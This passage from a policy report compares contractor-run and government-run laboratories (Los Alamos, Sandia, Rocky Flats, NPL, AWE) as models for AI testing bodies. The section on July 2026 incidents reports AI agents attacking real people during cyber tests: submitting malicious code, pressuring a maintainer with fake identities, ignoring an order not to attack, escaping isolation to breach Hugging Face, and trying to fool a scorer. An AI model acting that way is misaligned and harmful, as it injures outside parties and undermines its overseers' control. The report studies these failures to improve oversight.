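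A benefit to match the higher fee is hard to find. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a list of contract documents, includes a notice that cut the consortium's fixed fee for fiscal 2014 and revoked extra contract time it had already earned. According to ExchangeMonitor, the consortium could have stayed until 2026, but NNSA ended its contract early after a series of safety and management mishaps. The higher fee did not prevent these failures, though the contract allowed the government to penalize the consortium for them.

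Triad, the operator since 2018, is a non-profit. A University of California executive said that dropping the profit-seeking mindset was key to the winning bid (ExchangeMonitor, *Returning Los Alamos to Non-Profit Mindset Key to Big Triad Win*, 2018). The executive had an obvious interest in that explanation, since the university had also belonged to the previous, for-profit consortium. Triad is cheaper. It earned $33 million to $44 million a year in its first four years, which was $15 million to $26 million less than the consortium's main fee in 2016.

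Los Alamos is weak evidence about profit in general, because the same university was involved throughout, most of the staff stayed, and the government's supervision changed over time. But it gives little support to the idea that a larger fee buys better management. Even the consortium's fee was small compared with a budget of about $2 billion, and it went to the parent organisations, not to the scientists and technicians who did the work.

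### "What" and "how"

People who work with the laboratories often say that the sponsor should decide what to do and the laboratory should decide how. The Atomic Energy Commission had much the same idea in 1951, and sponsors and laboratories have argued about it ever since.

The division between deciding what work to do and deciding how to do it is hard to maintain because the department has to answer to Congress for whatever happens at its laboratories. If an operator wastes money, officials are likely to write a rule against that kind of waste. Triad, for example, needs government approval before spending more than $100,000 on a conference it sponsors. Each rule may be sensible, but together they can determine much of how the operator does its work.

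From the late 1980s, GAO and others criticised the Department of Energy for failing to hold its contractors accountable. The department responded with a rule that made contractors liable for negligence, and in 1994 it began a wider reform of its contracts. Later reviews criticised excessive control. The National Research Council's 2013 study of the weapons laboratories found that trust between them and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had eroded and that oversight had become a burden on scientific work.

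In 2014, a panel that Congress set up under Norman Augustine and Richard Mies described the relationship between NNSA and its contractors as dysfunctional. It found that officials checked compliance in detail instead of judging whether the laboratories were fulfilling their mission. It recommended replacing award fees with fixed fees, partly because arguments over ratings distracted both sides. Augustine may have been sympathetic to contractors, having once led Lockheed Martin, whose subsidiary ran the Sandia weapons laboratories, but the National Research Council had already reached a similar diagnosis.

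In 2015, a national commission on all 17 laboratories also called for a return to the original division of labour. It wanted the department to give the laboratories more freedom over how they worked and hold them responsible for the results. In exchange, the laboratories would have to be more open about what they were doing.

The complaints about weak accountability and excessive control can both be true. A sponsor can check thousands of small decisions and still have little idea whether the science is good or the money well spent. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2019) found that the department generally gave its M&O contractors high ratings and paid them over 90% of the available performance incentives, but reported too little about how well the contractors had spent money. Giving the laboratories more freedom would make this problem worse unless the department also got better at judging results.

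The argument over how the Department of Energy should oversee its contractors continues. *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the department had revised its rules for the laboratories to streamline oversight. Twelve days later, GAO published a report on weaknesses in the department's oversight of the contractors that clean up its nuclear sites.

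In AI testing, control over how the tests are run could also affect the findings. A ministry might reasonably tell a laboratory to find out whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. But if the ministry can also choose the test questions, limit the number of attempts or decide when to stop, it can make an unwelcome answer less likely. Triad's contract has a clause on intellectual and scientific freedom. An AI laboratory would need at least as much protection, because its results could embarrass a government that had praised a developer or wanted to use the developer's model.

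### When the contractor lobbies its sponsor

An operator that spends public money and knows more than its sponsor is well placed to influence the sponsor's decisions. The clearest example is Sandia, whose operator was a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

The subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, had held the contract since 1993. According to Federal News Network, the contract was due to expire in September 2012, but NNSA extended it twice without competition, first for 18 months and then for two years. Meanwhile, the department's inspector general found that Sandia had used federal funds to set up an in-house lobbying team. Federal Times (2015) described documents that laid out a strategy to influence members of Congress and federal officials. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that the targets included senior members of the Obama administration.

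In August 2015, Sandia agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle allegations that it had illegally used federal money between 2008 and 2012 to lobby for a contract extension without competition, according to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). Sandia did not admit liability. A spokeswoman quoted in Chemistry World's *Lockheed Martin subsidiary allegedly misappropriated public funds to lobby Congress* said that the company had believed the costs were allowable, but that in hindsight it had "acted too early and too independently". The settlement came out of Lockheed Martin's $26 million fee and took less than a fifth of it.

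The settlement does not prove that the lobbying worked. NNSA may have had good reasons to extend the contract, and it later held a competition, after which a Honeywell subsidiary took over the laboratories in 2017. But the case shows how capture can begin. Sandia's operator had a valuable contract to protect, public money to spend and regular contact with the officials who would decide its future. The inspector general, rather than the NNSA officials who managed the contract, exposed the lobbying.

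An operator of an AI testing laboratory would have the same interest in keeping its contract, and might also want business from the developers whose models it tested. The Energy Department's practice of requiring a separate company for each site would help with this second conflict, but the company's parent organisation could still have ties to developers. The parent could also still lobby with its own money, even if it were banned from using public money to do so.

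### GAO's high-risk list

Since 1990, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has kept the Department of Energy's contract management on its High Risk List of federal programs most vulnerable to waste and failure. GAO cited a record of inadequate oversight that left the department exposed to fraud, waste and abuse. The department was spending about 90% of its budget on contracts and large building projects.

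In 2009, GAO took the department's Office of Science off the list because its management had improved. The office also relies on M&O contractors to run its laboratories, which suggests that the form of contract was not the main problem. GAO later narrowed the remaining entry to contracts and projects worth more than $750 million at NNSA and at the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old nuclear sites. An AI testing laboratory would probably resemble a science laboratory more than a construction project of that size.

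The entry was still there in August 2026, when GAO (2026) reported on the cleanup contracts. According to Executive Gov, GAO found that some of these contracts had no clear consequences tied to the contractors' own systems for finding problems. Officials said they relied on incident reports and conversations with field offices, but they could not show how this information influenced their priorities. The cleanup office had lost a third of its staff between fiscal 2023 and 2025. In July, GAO (2026) said that 24 of its priority recommendations to the Energy Department were still open.

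Competition has helped less than its supporters hoped, partly because the department has rarely considered other arrangements. Defense Daily's *GAO Directs DoE to Explore M&O Contracting Alternatives* reported that, for 16 of the 22 contracts in GAO's 2016 study, officials considered only extending the contract or seeking new bids. They could, for instance, have moved support services into a separate contract. The supply of bidders seems adequate, as GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2023) found that most of the department's large contracts attracted several offers.

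### The case for the model

The department defends M&O contracts mainly by citing the laboratories' achievements. The laboratories have produced a steady flow of Nobel laureates and hundreds of winners of an annual award for new technology, and M&O contractors have designed and built every nuclear warhead in the American arsenal. But the laboratories also had large budgets and unique equipment for decades, and nobody knows how well civil servants would have done with the same resources.

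The government turned to contractors in the 1940s because it did not employ the people it needed, and it is now in a similar position with AI. Laboratory staff work for the contractor, so it can recruit them outside the civil service system. But the department reviews senior pay, and Triad's contract caps how much of it the government will reimburse. An AI laboratory under these rules could probably pay more than a ministry but would struggle to match the leading developers.

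Continuity is the other main advantage. A laboratory can plan research over many years because the staff, equipment and records stay in place even if the operator changes. A testing laboratory could therefore keep running old evaluations and compare each new model with earlier ones.

But the same permanence can make a laboratory slow to take on new work. M&O contractors generally need the department's approval to accept outside projects, and they may not use their government facilities to compete with private firms. Another agency that wanted an Energy Department laboratory to test an AI model would normally have to show that the work did not compete with private industry. That is easier to show for tests that involve nuclear secrets than for ordinary software or cyber tests, which several companies already sell.

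## Safety and security failures under each arrangement

Public employees and private companies have had serious failures, as contractors did at Los Alamos, often for similar reasons. The Los Alamos mishaps therefore may not show that contractors are especially bad at running dangerous sites.

The official inquiries into the failures below explain why each one happened, which helps separate the effects of a contract from problems that occur under any arrangement. The cases cannot show which arrangement is safest, because they leave out similar sites where nothing went wrong. Contractors also run nearly all American nuclear weapons sites, so most accidents there are bound to happen under contractors.

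### Rocky Flats and self-regulation

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. The government owned the plant, and the aerospace company Rockwell International began operating it in 1975. On 6 June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it on suspicion of environmental crimes. In 1992, Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten violations of hazardous waste and clean water laws and paid an $18.5 million fine, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

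Rockwell argued that the Energy Department had known how the plant handled its waste and had approved of it. Members of the grand jury objected to the settlement because they thought individuals at the company and the department should face charges. A congressional subcommittee also criticised the prosecutors for settling too cheaply.

The department had conflicting roles at Rocky Flats because it needed the plant's product and was also responsible for regulating its nuclear safety. It owned and funded the plant, and no other American plant was making the cores, so any halt for safety also halted warhead production. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, has no authority over most of the department's sites. The department had also claimed that the main hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a federal court ruled against it in 1984.

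This self-regulation largely continues. States and the Environmental Protection Agency now enforce environmental law at the sites, but the department still writes the nuclear safety rules for its contractors, inspects their work and fines them for violations. It tried external regulation with the NRC at a few sites in the late 1990s and decided against it.

The cleanup of Rocky Flats ended in 2005 and cost about $7 billion, although much of the contamination predated Rockwell's operation of the plant. In 2016, Rockwell and the previous operator, Dow Chemical, settled a lawsuit by neighbouring landowners for $375 million. The government had indemnified both companies, so taxpayers paid most of the bill.

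### Three failures at Los Alamos

In July 2004, the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work at the laboratory after staff could not find two classified computer disks and a laser injured a student's eye. Some work did not restart until early 2005. Investigators concluded that the missing disks had never existed and that staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks nobody made. The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $121 million, but NNSA, its sponsor, thought the cost could be as high as $370 million. NNSA cut the University of California's fee for that year by about two thirds, a reduction of less than $6 million.

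By June 2013, the for-profit consortium was running the laboratory. That month, the director paused most work in the plutonium facility because of weaknesses in criticality safety, the practice of keeping nuclear material from starting an accidental chain reaction. Two years earlier, technicians had placed several plutonium rods dangerously close together to take a photograph. Many of the laboratory's criticality specialists had left before the pause, and replacing them was slow because few people have the training. Nobody was hurt, but some operations stayed closed for about three years.

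The most expensive of the three failures came in February 2014, when a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in southern New Mexico, exposing about 20 workers to low levels of radiation. The Energy Department's accident investigators found that workers at Los Alamos had packed the waste with a wheat-based cat litter, which reacted with the waste's nitrate salts. The laboratory's procedure had called for an organic absorbent, and its reviewers had not noticed the danger. Los Alamos was trying to remove thousands of drums by June 2014, a deadline it had agreed with the state. The investigators also criticised the department's own offices for weak oversight.

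The repository closed for almost three years. The department expected the recovery to cost about $500 million and agreed to a settlement with New Mexico worth about $74 million. NNSA paid the consortium only about $6 million of the $63 million it could have earned that year. Losing about $57 million was a severe penalty for the consortium, but that amount was only about a tenth of the combined recovery and settlement costs.

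### The break-in at Y-12

In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Before a guard arrested them, they painted slogans on the outside of the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium.

The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had responded poorly to alarms and that important security equipment had been broken for months. One contractor ran the plant and maintained the equipment, while another supplied the guards. The guards had stopped worrying about alarms because false ones were so frequent. NNSA officials knew that repairs were late, but they thought the policy was to watch the contractors without interfering.

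That policy was partly a reaction to complaints about excessive supervision, like those at the weapons laboratories. At Y-12, however, federal officials needed to insist on repairs. NNSA cut the plant operator's fee by about $12 million, and the guard company lost its contract.

### A reactor run by civil servants

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland, run by its own employees. On 3 February 2021, as they were restarting the reactor after refuelling, a fuel element overheated and partly melted because nobody had latched it properly. Radiation doses to the public stayed far below the legal limit.

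In its inquiry, NIST blamed inadequate training, incomplete written procedures, failure to enforce existing procedures, poor equipment for checking the latches, and weak supervision by managers. Experienced operators had retired, and the training had not made up for the loss.

These problems resemble those in the Los Alamos plutonium facility, even though the reactor's operators were civil servants with no fee at stake. Unlike the Energy Department's weapons sites, the reactor had an external regulator, the NRC, which had not prevented the accident but could keep the reactor closed until NIST made changes. The NRC allowed a restart in March 2023, after two years in which scientists could not use the reactor for research. Its settlement with NIST required a long list of improvements but no fine.

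### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright, in the south of England. The virus was a laboratory strain that both the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, and Merial, a private vaccine maker, worked with at Pirbright.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains shared by Merial and the public institute. Building work had left contaminated soil exposed, and lorries had probably carried some of it past the farms. Merial sent far more virus into the drains because it grew the virus in bulk, but the institute was responsible for the pipes. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed repair. The institute, Merial and the government had discussed the work but had not agreed who would pay for it.

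The agriculture ministry licensed both laboratories and was also one of the institute's main customers. A later review recommended moving regulation to the Health and Safety Executive, partly because of this conflict. The outbreak cost the government about £47 million and farmers perhaps £100 million. The local council prosecuted no one because it had too little evidence.

### UK AISI's cyber test

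The AI incidents of July 2026 also occurred under several arrangements. The first began during a test by UK AISI, whose staff are public employees. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It did 122 runs across seven models, and in ten of them an agent took action against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

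In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm, but said that several had failed only because people were vigilant.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had judged this setup an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It had not explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some correctly configured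 runs, so the mistake was only part of the cause.

Nobody was watching the runs live. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then, some agents had found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left on the internet.

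Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, which matches UK AISI's count. The two organisations studied the incident separately but shared their findings.

UK AISI's researchers then tested whether better information would have stopped the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it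 still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the order might have worked better in the original instructions than in a summary of past work. Even so, an evaluator can't safely rely on an agent to respect the limits of a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise argues that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

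The main setback for UK AISI was the two-month pause in its riskiest cyber tests. The institute accepted that its own choices had contributed to the incident and did not blame an individual. By November, it was sharing transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

A private evaluator could have made a similar mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in a third party's environment. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. UK AISI had allowed access on purpose, but neither its environment nor the third party's had a barrier that stopped the agents in time.

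### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was larger and happened at the developer itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

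METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They thought the scoring system would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

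The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. The security team took the service offline the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found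 and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The agents were communicating again by 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day, after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

OpenAI had also not switched on its automated monitors for these tests, although it already used them to read the reasoning of many models during training and of most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the first breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident. Such monitors can also miss misconduct when a model reasons its way into thinking that the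 targets are not real. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for that reason.

The outside investigation did not settle who at OpenAI was responsible. Wijk and colleagues spent six days there and focused on the agents' behaviour, leaving aside OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its post describes them as failures of process and blames no individual. OpenAI promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem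 within 30 minutes. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run.

METR may be able to examine Anthropic's third-party incidents more thoroughly. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and lets it see transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic says its employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

### Causes that recur

Accident inquiries usually find a warning that someone ignored. Similar warnings may exist at many sites that never have an accident, so the causes given below are plausible but unproven. The inquiries also differed in independence, since the Energy Department, NIST, UK AISI and OpenAI all investigated failures for which they were partly responsible.

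Production pressure is clearest at Rocky Flats, which was the only source of a product the government badly wanted, and in the rush to remove waste from Los Alamos. In neither case did the pressure come mainly from the contractor's profits, which suggests that public employees would have felt it too. AI evaluators face similar pressure because they have to finish tests while the results still matter. A developer that wants to release a model, or a ministry that wants an early answer, has a reason to restart a suspended test quickly. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after taking a compromised system offline, though it has not said that commercial pressure caused the decision.

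Unclear responsibility contributed to failures under several arrangements. At Y-12, the guards depended on equipment that another company had to repair, while federal officials thought they should not interfere. At Pirbright, one organisation was responsible for the drains and another put the most virus into them. At OpenAI, some people saw the message board first and different people decided whether to resume testing. A contract can make responsibility less clear by splitting a task between companies, but at OpenAI it was unclear within a single company. An AI testing laboratory would need to name the person who can stop a run and make sure that person knows about earlier warnings.

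The loss of experienced staff weakened safety at both the contractor-run plutonium facility and the civil service reactor. Experience with one generation of models can also mislead AI evaluators about the next. UK AISI had skilled staff and had run similar tests safely before, which may have made open internet access seem less dangerous than it had become.

Most of the cases involve self-regulation. The Energy Department regulated sites whose products it needed, the British agriculture ministry licensed a laboratory whose research it bought, and UK AISI and OpenAI largely set the safety rules for their own tests. The main exception is the NIST reactor, where the accident happened despite an external regulator, so outside regulation does not guarantee safety.

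Contractor operation made the most difference after a failure, when the government could fine Rockwell, cut the operators' fees at Los Alamos and Y-12, and replace an operator. It had no comparable way to punish NIST, since a fine on a public agency mostly moves public money around. But the contractors' penalties were small compared with the damage, and indemnities left the government paying most of the largest bills.

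### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the closest thing to an independent watchdog for the Energy Department's self-regulated sites. Congress founded the five-member board in 1988. According to the National Academy of Public Administration, its mission is to give the secretary of energy independent analysis, advice and recommendations on safety. The secretary has to respond publicly to a recommendation but can reject it, and the board cannot fine a contractor or close a building. The board covers safety but not physical security, so the break-in at Y-12 is weak evidence of how well it works.

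The board had trouble hiring technical staff, but GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991) found that it had still made recommendations about four major facilities in its first year. One was Rocky Flats, where the board asked for a thorough review before plutonium work restarted.

The board's work at Los Alamos is better evidence of what it can do. In 2009, the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at the plutonium facility could expose people outside the site to radiation far above the department's guideline. The laboratory then strengthened the building and reduced the amount of plutonium at risk. In May 2013, the board's staff reviewed criticality safety there and found serious weaknesses, shortly before the director paused work. But the pause came two years after the dangerous photograph, and the board did not prevent the mistake that led to the burst drum in 2014.

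These examples suggest that outside experts can find problems that a contractor and its sponsor have missed or tolerated. They can't show how many accidents the board has prevented, because nobody investigates an accident that didn't happen. The board also depends on the department to act on its findings, so it tends to work slowly.

The board also depends on the department for information. In 2018, the department issued an order on how its staff and contractors should deal with the board. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that the order restricted the board's access to information in ways that the law did not. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and the two bodies signed an agreement on access in 2022. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access to facilities, personnel, and information", but in July 2026 the board told Congress that the department was still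 withholding information and breaking the agreement, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026).

The board's resident inspectors make it harder to withhold information from the board, but GAO found in 2020 that only five of the ten active sites had them.

Some of the board's problems were internal. Assessments in 2018 found a dysfunctional organisational culture, and reviewers reported that the board had become less effective in dealing with Congress and the department. By 2025, it had fully carried out 36 of the 41 recommendations that GAO checked, and morale had improved. But it was short of members, as Barber (2025) reported in *DNFSB makes agency fixes, but needs members, GAO finds*, and was responsible for overseeing about 100 facilities.

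An AI safety board built on this model could examine how a government laboratory or a developer contains its agents, and publish its findings. If it could only advise, it would have the same weakness. The NRC could keep NIST's reactor closed until it was satisfied with the changes, whereas an advisory board in OpenAI's case could only have urged the company not to restart its tests on 7 July. It could have done so only if someone had told it about the message board in May.

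## British laboratories handed to contractors and taken back

Accidents at different sites are hard to compare because the sites do different work. Britain offers a closer comparison because, since the 1990s, it has handed several government laboratories and nuclear sites to contractors to run and later taken the sites back, usually with the same staff and buildings. Budgets and missions also changed over those years, so even these cases can't isolate the effect of who ran the sites.

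### The National Physical Laboratory under Serco

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), in south-west London, keeps Britain's standards for measuring time, length, mass and other quantities, as NIST does in the United States. It is the closest parallel to an AI testing body, because its measurements are of little use unless people trust them.

In 1993, the trade department began a review of all its laboratories, including the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006) explains that the review ruled out selling NPL, because buyers showed little interest and the laboratory had to look independent, but identified possible advantages in hiring a company to manage it. The government did sell other laboratories in the 1990s, including the Building Research Establishment.

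The government invited five consortia to bid, and Serco, a British company that runs public services under contract, won. The minister told Parliament that Serco offered better value than either its nearest rival or keeping NPL as a government agency (Hansard, 1995). Serco took over on 1 October 1995. Nearly all the staff moved to a Serco subsidiary, NPL Management Ltd, which rented the buildings from the state for £1.6 million a year.

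Unlike the operator at Los Alamos, Serco received no management fee, only payment for the work it did and £1.55 million for one-off start-up costs (Hansard, 1995). The two sides agreed the rates before the contract began, and Hansard (1996) records that the department could end the five-year deal early without a penalty. The fixed rates gave Serco a strong reason to cut costs, and Hart and colleagues' model predicts that quality may suffer under such a contract. The department's main protections were a clause requiring NPL to remain one of the world's great measurement laboratories and an arrangement for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to advise the minister on the laboratory's long-term capability.

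The quality of NPL's work does not seem to have suffered. Whelan (2000), in *Management of scientific institutions NPL 1995–98*, studied the laboratory three years after the change, asking staff, industry and research partners about qualities such as integrity. Whelan found no harm to the science or to NPL's international standing. Costs had fallen significantly, and freer recruitment had brought in younger scientists, but the laboratory's culture had hardly changed and it was still slow to respond to customers.

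*Successful contractorisation* (Wallard, 2001), an account from inside NPL, reported that the laboratory had gained about 150 scientists, an increase of roughly 20%. That would mean a total of about 900, which is hard to reconcile with the 450 given in *Re Contract* (2003), Serco's notice that it was the preferred bidder for a second contract. The new contract was worth about £500 million over ten years.

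In 2012, the National Physical Laboratory told a parliamentary committee that its commercial revenue had tripled since 2004, to nearly £25 million out of a turnover of £70 million, and that its publications and citations had more than doubled. NPL was not a neutral source, because Serco was still running it and it was arguing for private involvement in public laboratories. But the minister who ended Serco's contract later that year also ranked NPL among the world's top three measurement institutes.

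Outside checks may explain why cost-cutting did so little damage. National measurement institutes regularly measure the same things and compare results, so institutes in Paris or Washington would probably notice a serious error at Teddington. A weak AI test is easier to miss, because few other bodies have the same access to the model. A government that hired a contractor to test AI could get some of this protection by requiring the contractor to run regular joint tests with another country's institute.

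### New laboratories that missed their specification

The project to build NPL's new laboratories went much worse. In July 1998, the department signed a separate 25-year contract with Laser, a company owned equally by Serco and the construction group John Laing. Laser would borrow the money to build and maintain more than 400 laboratories. Once they were ready, the department would pay £11.5 million a year, rising with inflation. The department had considered including NPL's research in the same contract but decided nobody could specify 25 years of science in advance.

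Some rooms had to stay within 0.1°C of a set temperature. After signing the contract, the builder tested a mock-up at about 750 points. Between 17% and 98% of the points passed, depending on the set-up. The best result came with every source of heat switched off, including the lights.

The department doubted the design from the start but did not impose its own solution, because it wanted the blame for any failure to stay with the private companies. This protected taxpayers, but it also meant people who could see a problem held back from fixing it. Laser was paying the builder mainly for progress rather than for rooms that met the specification. By autumn 2001, the builder had received £76 million of its £82 million price but had finished only nine of the 16 modules.

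The modules were between seven and 46 months late. Eight laboratories still exceeded their limits on low-frequency noise, apparently because of the air conditioning that controlled the temperature. In December 2004, the department paid £75 million to end the contract and took over the remaining work. The private companies and their lenders lost at least £100 million. The department had spent £122 million on buildings worth £85 million.

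The National Audit Office concluded that the contract had moved much of the risk to the private sector but had not given full value for money, at least in the short to medium term. NPL's scientists had kept working in their old laboratories, so the department never had to accept inadequate rooms to keep research going. The auditors recommended that bidders for technically difficult projects show that their designs work before signing, for instance with a prototype. The same advice would suit a secure site for testing AI agents, where a flaw in the barriers might go unnoticed until an agent escaped.

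### NPL back in public ownership

In November 2012, the science minister David Willetts announced that he would not extend Serco's contract to run the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). In *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)*, Willetts (2012) said he wanted universities to become partners with a long-term stake in the laboratory, which a time-limited contract could not give them. He did not suggest that Serco had failed.

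The business department took ownership of NPL Management Ltd itself on 1 January 2015, so staff kept the same employer. The universities of Surrey and Strathclyde joined as partners in March and agreed to invest £10 million over five years, according to the University of Surrey's *Launch of new partnership arrangement for future operation* (2015).

Job cuts followed. Physics World's *Job cuts loom at UK's National Physical Laboratory* (2016) reported that NPL planned up to 50 compulsory redundancies among its roughly 780 staff as it moved towards quantum technology and data science. The staff union thought voluntary departures could bring the total close to 70, or about 15% of the scientists. It feared that NPL would lose decades of experience before working out which skills it needed. Managers replied that NPL had more than 50 vacancies and that many people could move to other roles.

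The quality of the science again seems to have stayed high. The National Physical Laboratory's *Annual Review 2016* cites an independent review that judged most of the laboratory's work internationally leading. Assessors had also praised its work under Serco.

NPL has since grown a great deal. The National Physical Laboratory's *NPL Management Limited annual report and financial statements 2025* (2026) gives revenue of £200.8 million and figures that imply about 1,450 full-time staff. But large government programmes drove most of the latest growth, and NPL might also have grown under Serco with the same orders. NPL made an operating profit of only £0.4 million. It considers public sector policy when setting pay, and it lists difficulty attracting and keeping talented people among its most serious risks.

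Public ownership did not end contracting either. Find Tender's *DSIT NMS* (2025), a procurement notice, shows the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology buying £15.8 million of work from NPL without a competition, because no other supplier could do it. The department now owns NPL outright and also houses UK AISI, so it runs public testing through two kinds of organisation. Unlike UK AISI, NPL is a company with its own staff and board, on which the department has one seat and the partner universities have two. This structure puts more distance between ministers and daily work, and it is already used for security testing, as NPL runs a laboratory that checks telecoms equipment before operators install it. But the distance is limited because the department is both NPL's owner and a major customer.

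### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. The Ministry of Defence ran it directly until 1993. By the late 1980s, the warheads for the new Trident missiles were running late and AWE was short of staff. A 1989 review by Francis Tombs, the chairman of Rolls-Royce, recommended bringing in a contractor.

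According to Hansard (2020), a consortium called Hunting-BRAE took over the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) in 1993, and AWE Management Ltd won a 25-year contract to run it in 1999. By 2020, Lockheed Martin owned 51% of AWE Management, and Serco and the engineering company Jacobs owned 24.5% each. Serco expected about £17 million in profit from AWE that year, according to London South East (2020), an investors' website. If the three companies shared profits in proportion to their holdings, their combined profit would have been about £70 million.

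The ministry complained mostly about value for money. The National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020) examined three military nuclear construction projects, including MENSA, a new plant at Burghfield for assembling and dismantling warheads.

| Project | Who owned the site | Who ran the site | First estimate | Forecast in 2019 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
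| MENSA, Burghfield | The state | AWE | £734m | £1,806m (up 146%) | 6.3 years |
| Submarine assembly, Barrow | BAE Systems | BAE Systems | £111m | £240m (up 116%) | 1.7 years |
| Reactor core factory, Derby | Rolls-Royce | Rolls-Royce | £328m | £474m (up 45%) | 5.1 years |

The Derby figure leaves out construction of a second building, so the true increase was probably larger.

AWE's contract was flawed because it paid the company extra fees when work slipped, and work slipped partly because the ministry needed to save money within a financial year. Neither AWE nor the ministry supervised the builders properly, and both lacked commercial expertise. The ministry also started construction before it had settled what it wanted, which explains 48% of the combined overspending on the three projects. The National Audit Office found that the ministry had made the same mistakes more than 30 years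 earlier, when it still ran AWE itself.

Quin (2020), in *AWE*, told Parliament that the ministry had ended the contract early under a clause that did not require it to prove fault. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a ministry witness told MPs that taking AWE in-house would give better value, more agility and more direct responsibility for results. In mid-2021, the operating company, AWE plc, became a public body wholly owned by the ministry.

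Taking AWE back removed the consortium's profit and the fees for delay, but it could not supply missing nuclear skills or stop a ministry from building too early. The results since then are hard for outsiders to judge, because the government keeps the cost of its replacement warhead secret and because AWE now has far more money to spend. The government's 2025 defence review promised £15 billion for warheads in that parliament. The safety record is also hard to compare. Under the consortium, an explosives fire in 2010 burned a worker and led to a £200,000 fine, but regulators continued to judge the sites safe to operate.

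### Sellafield

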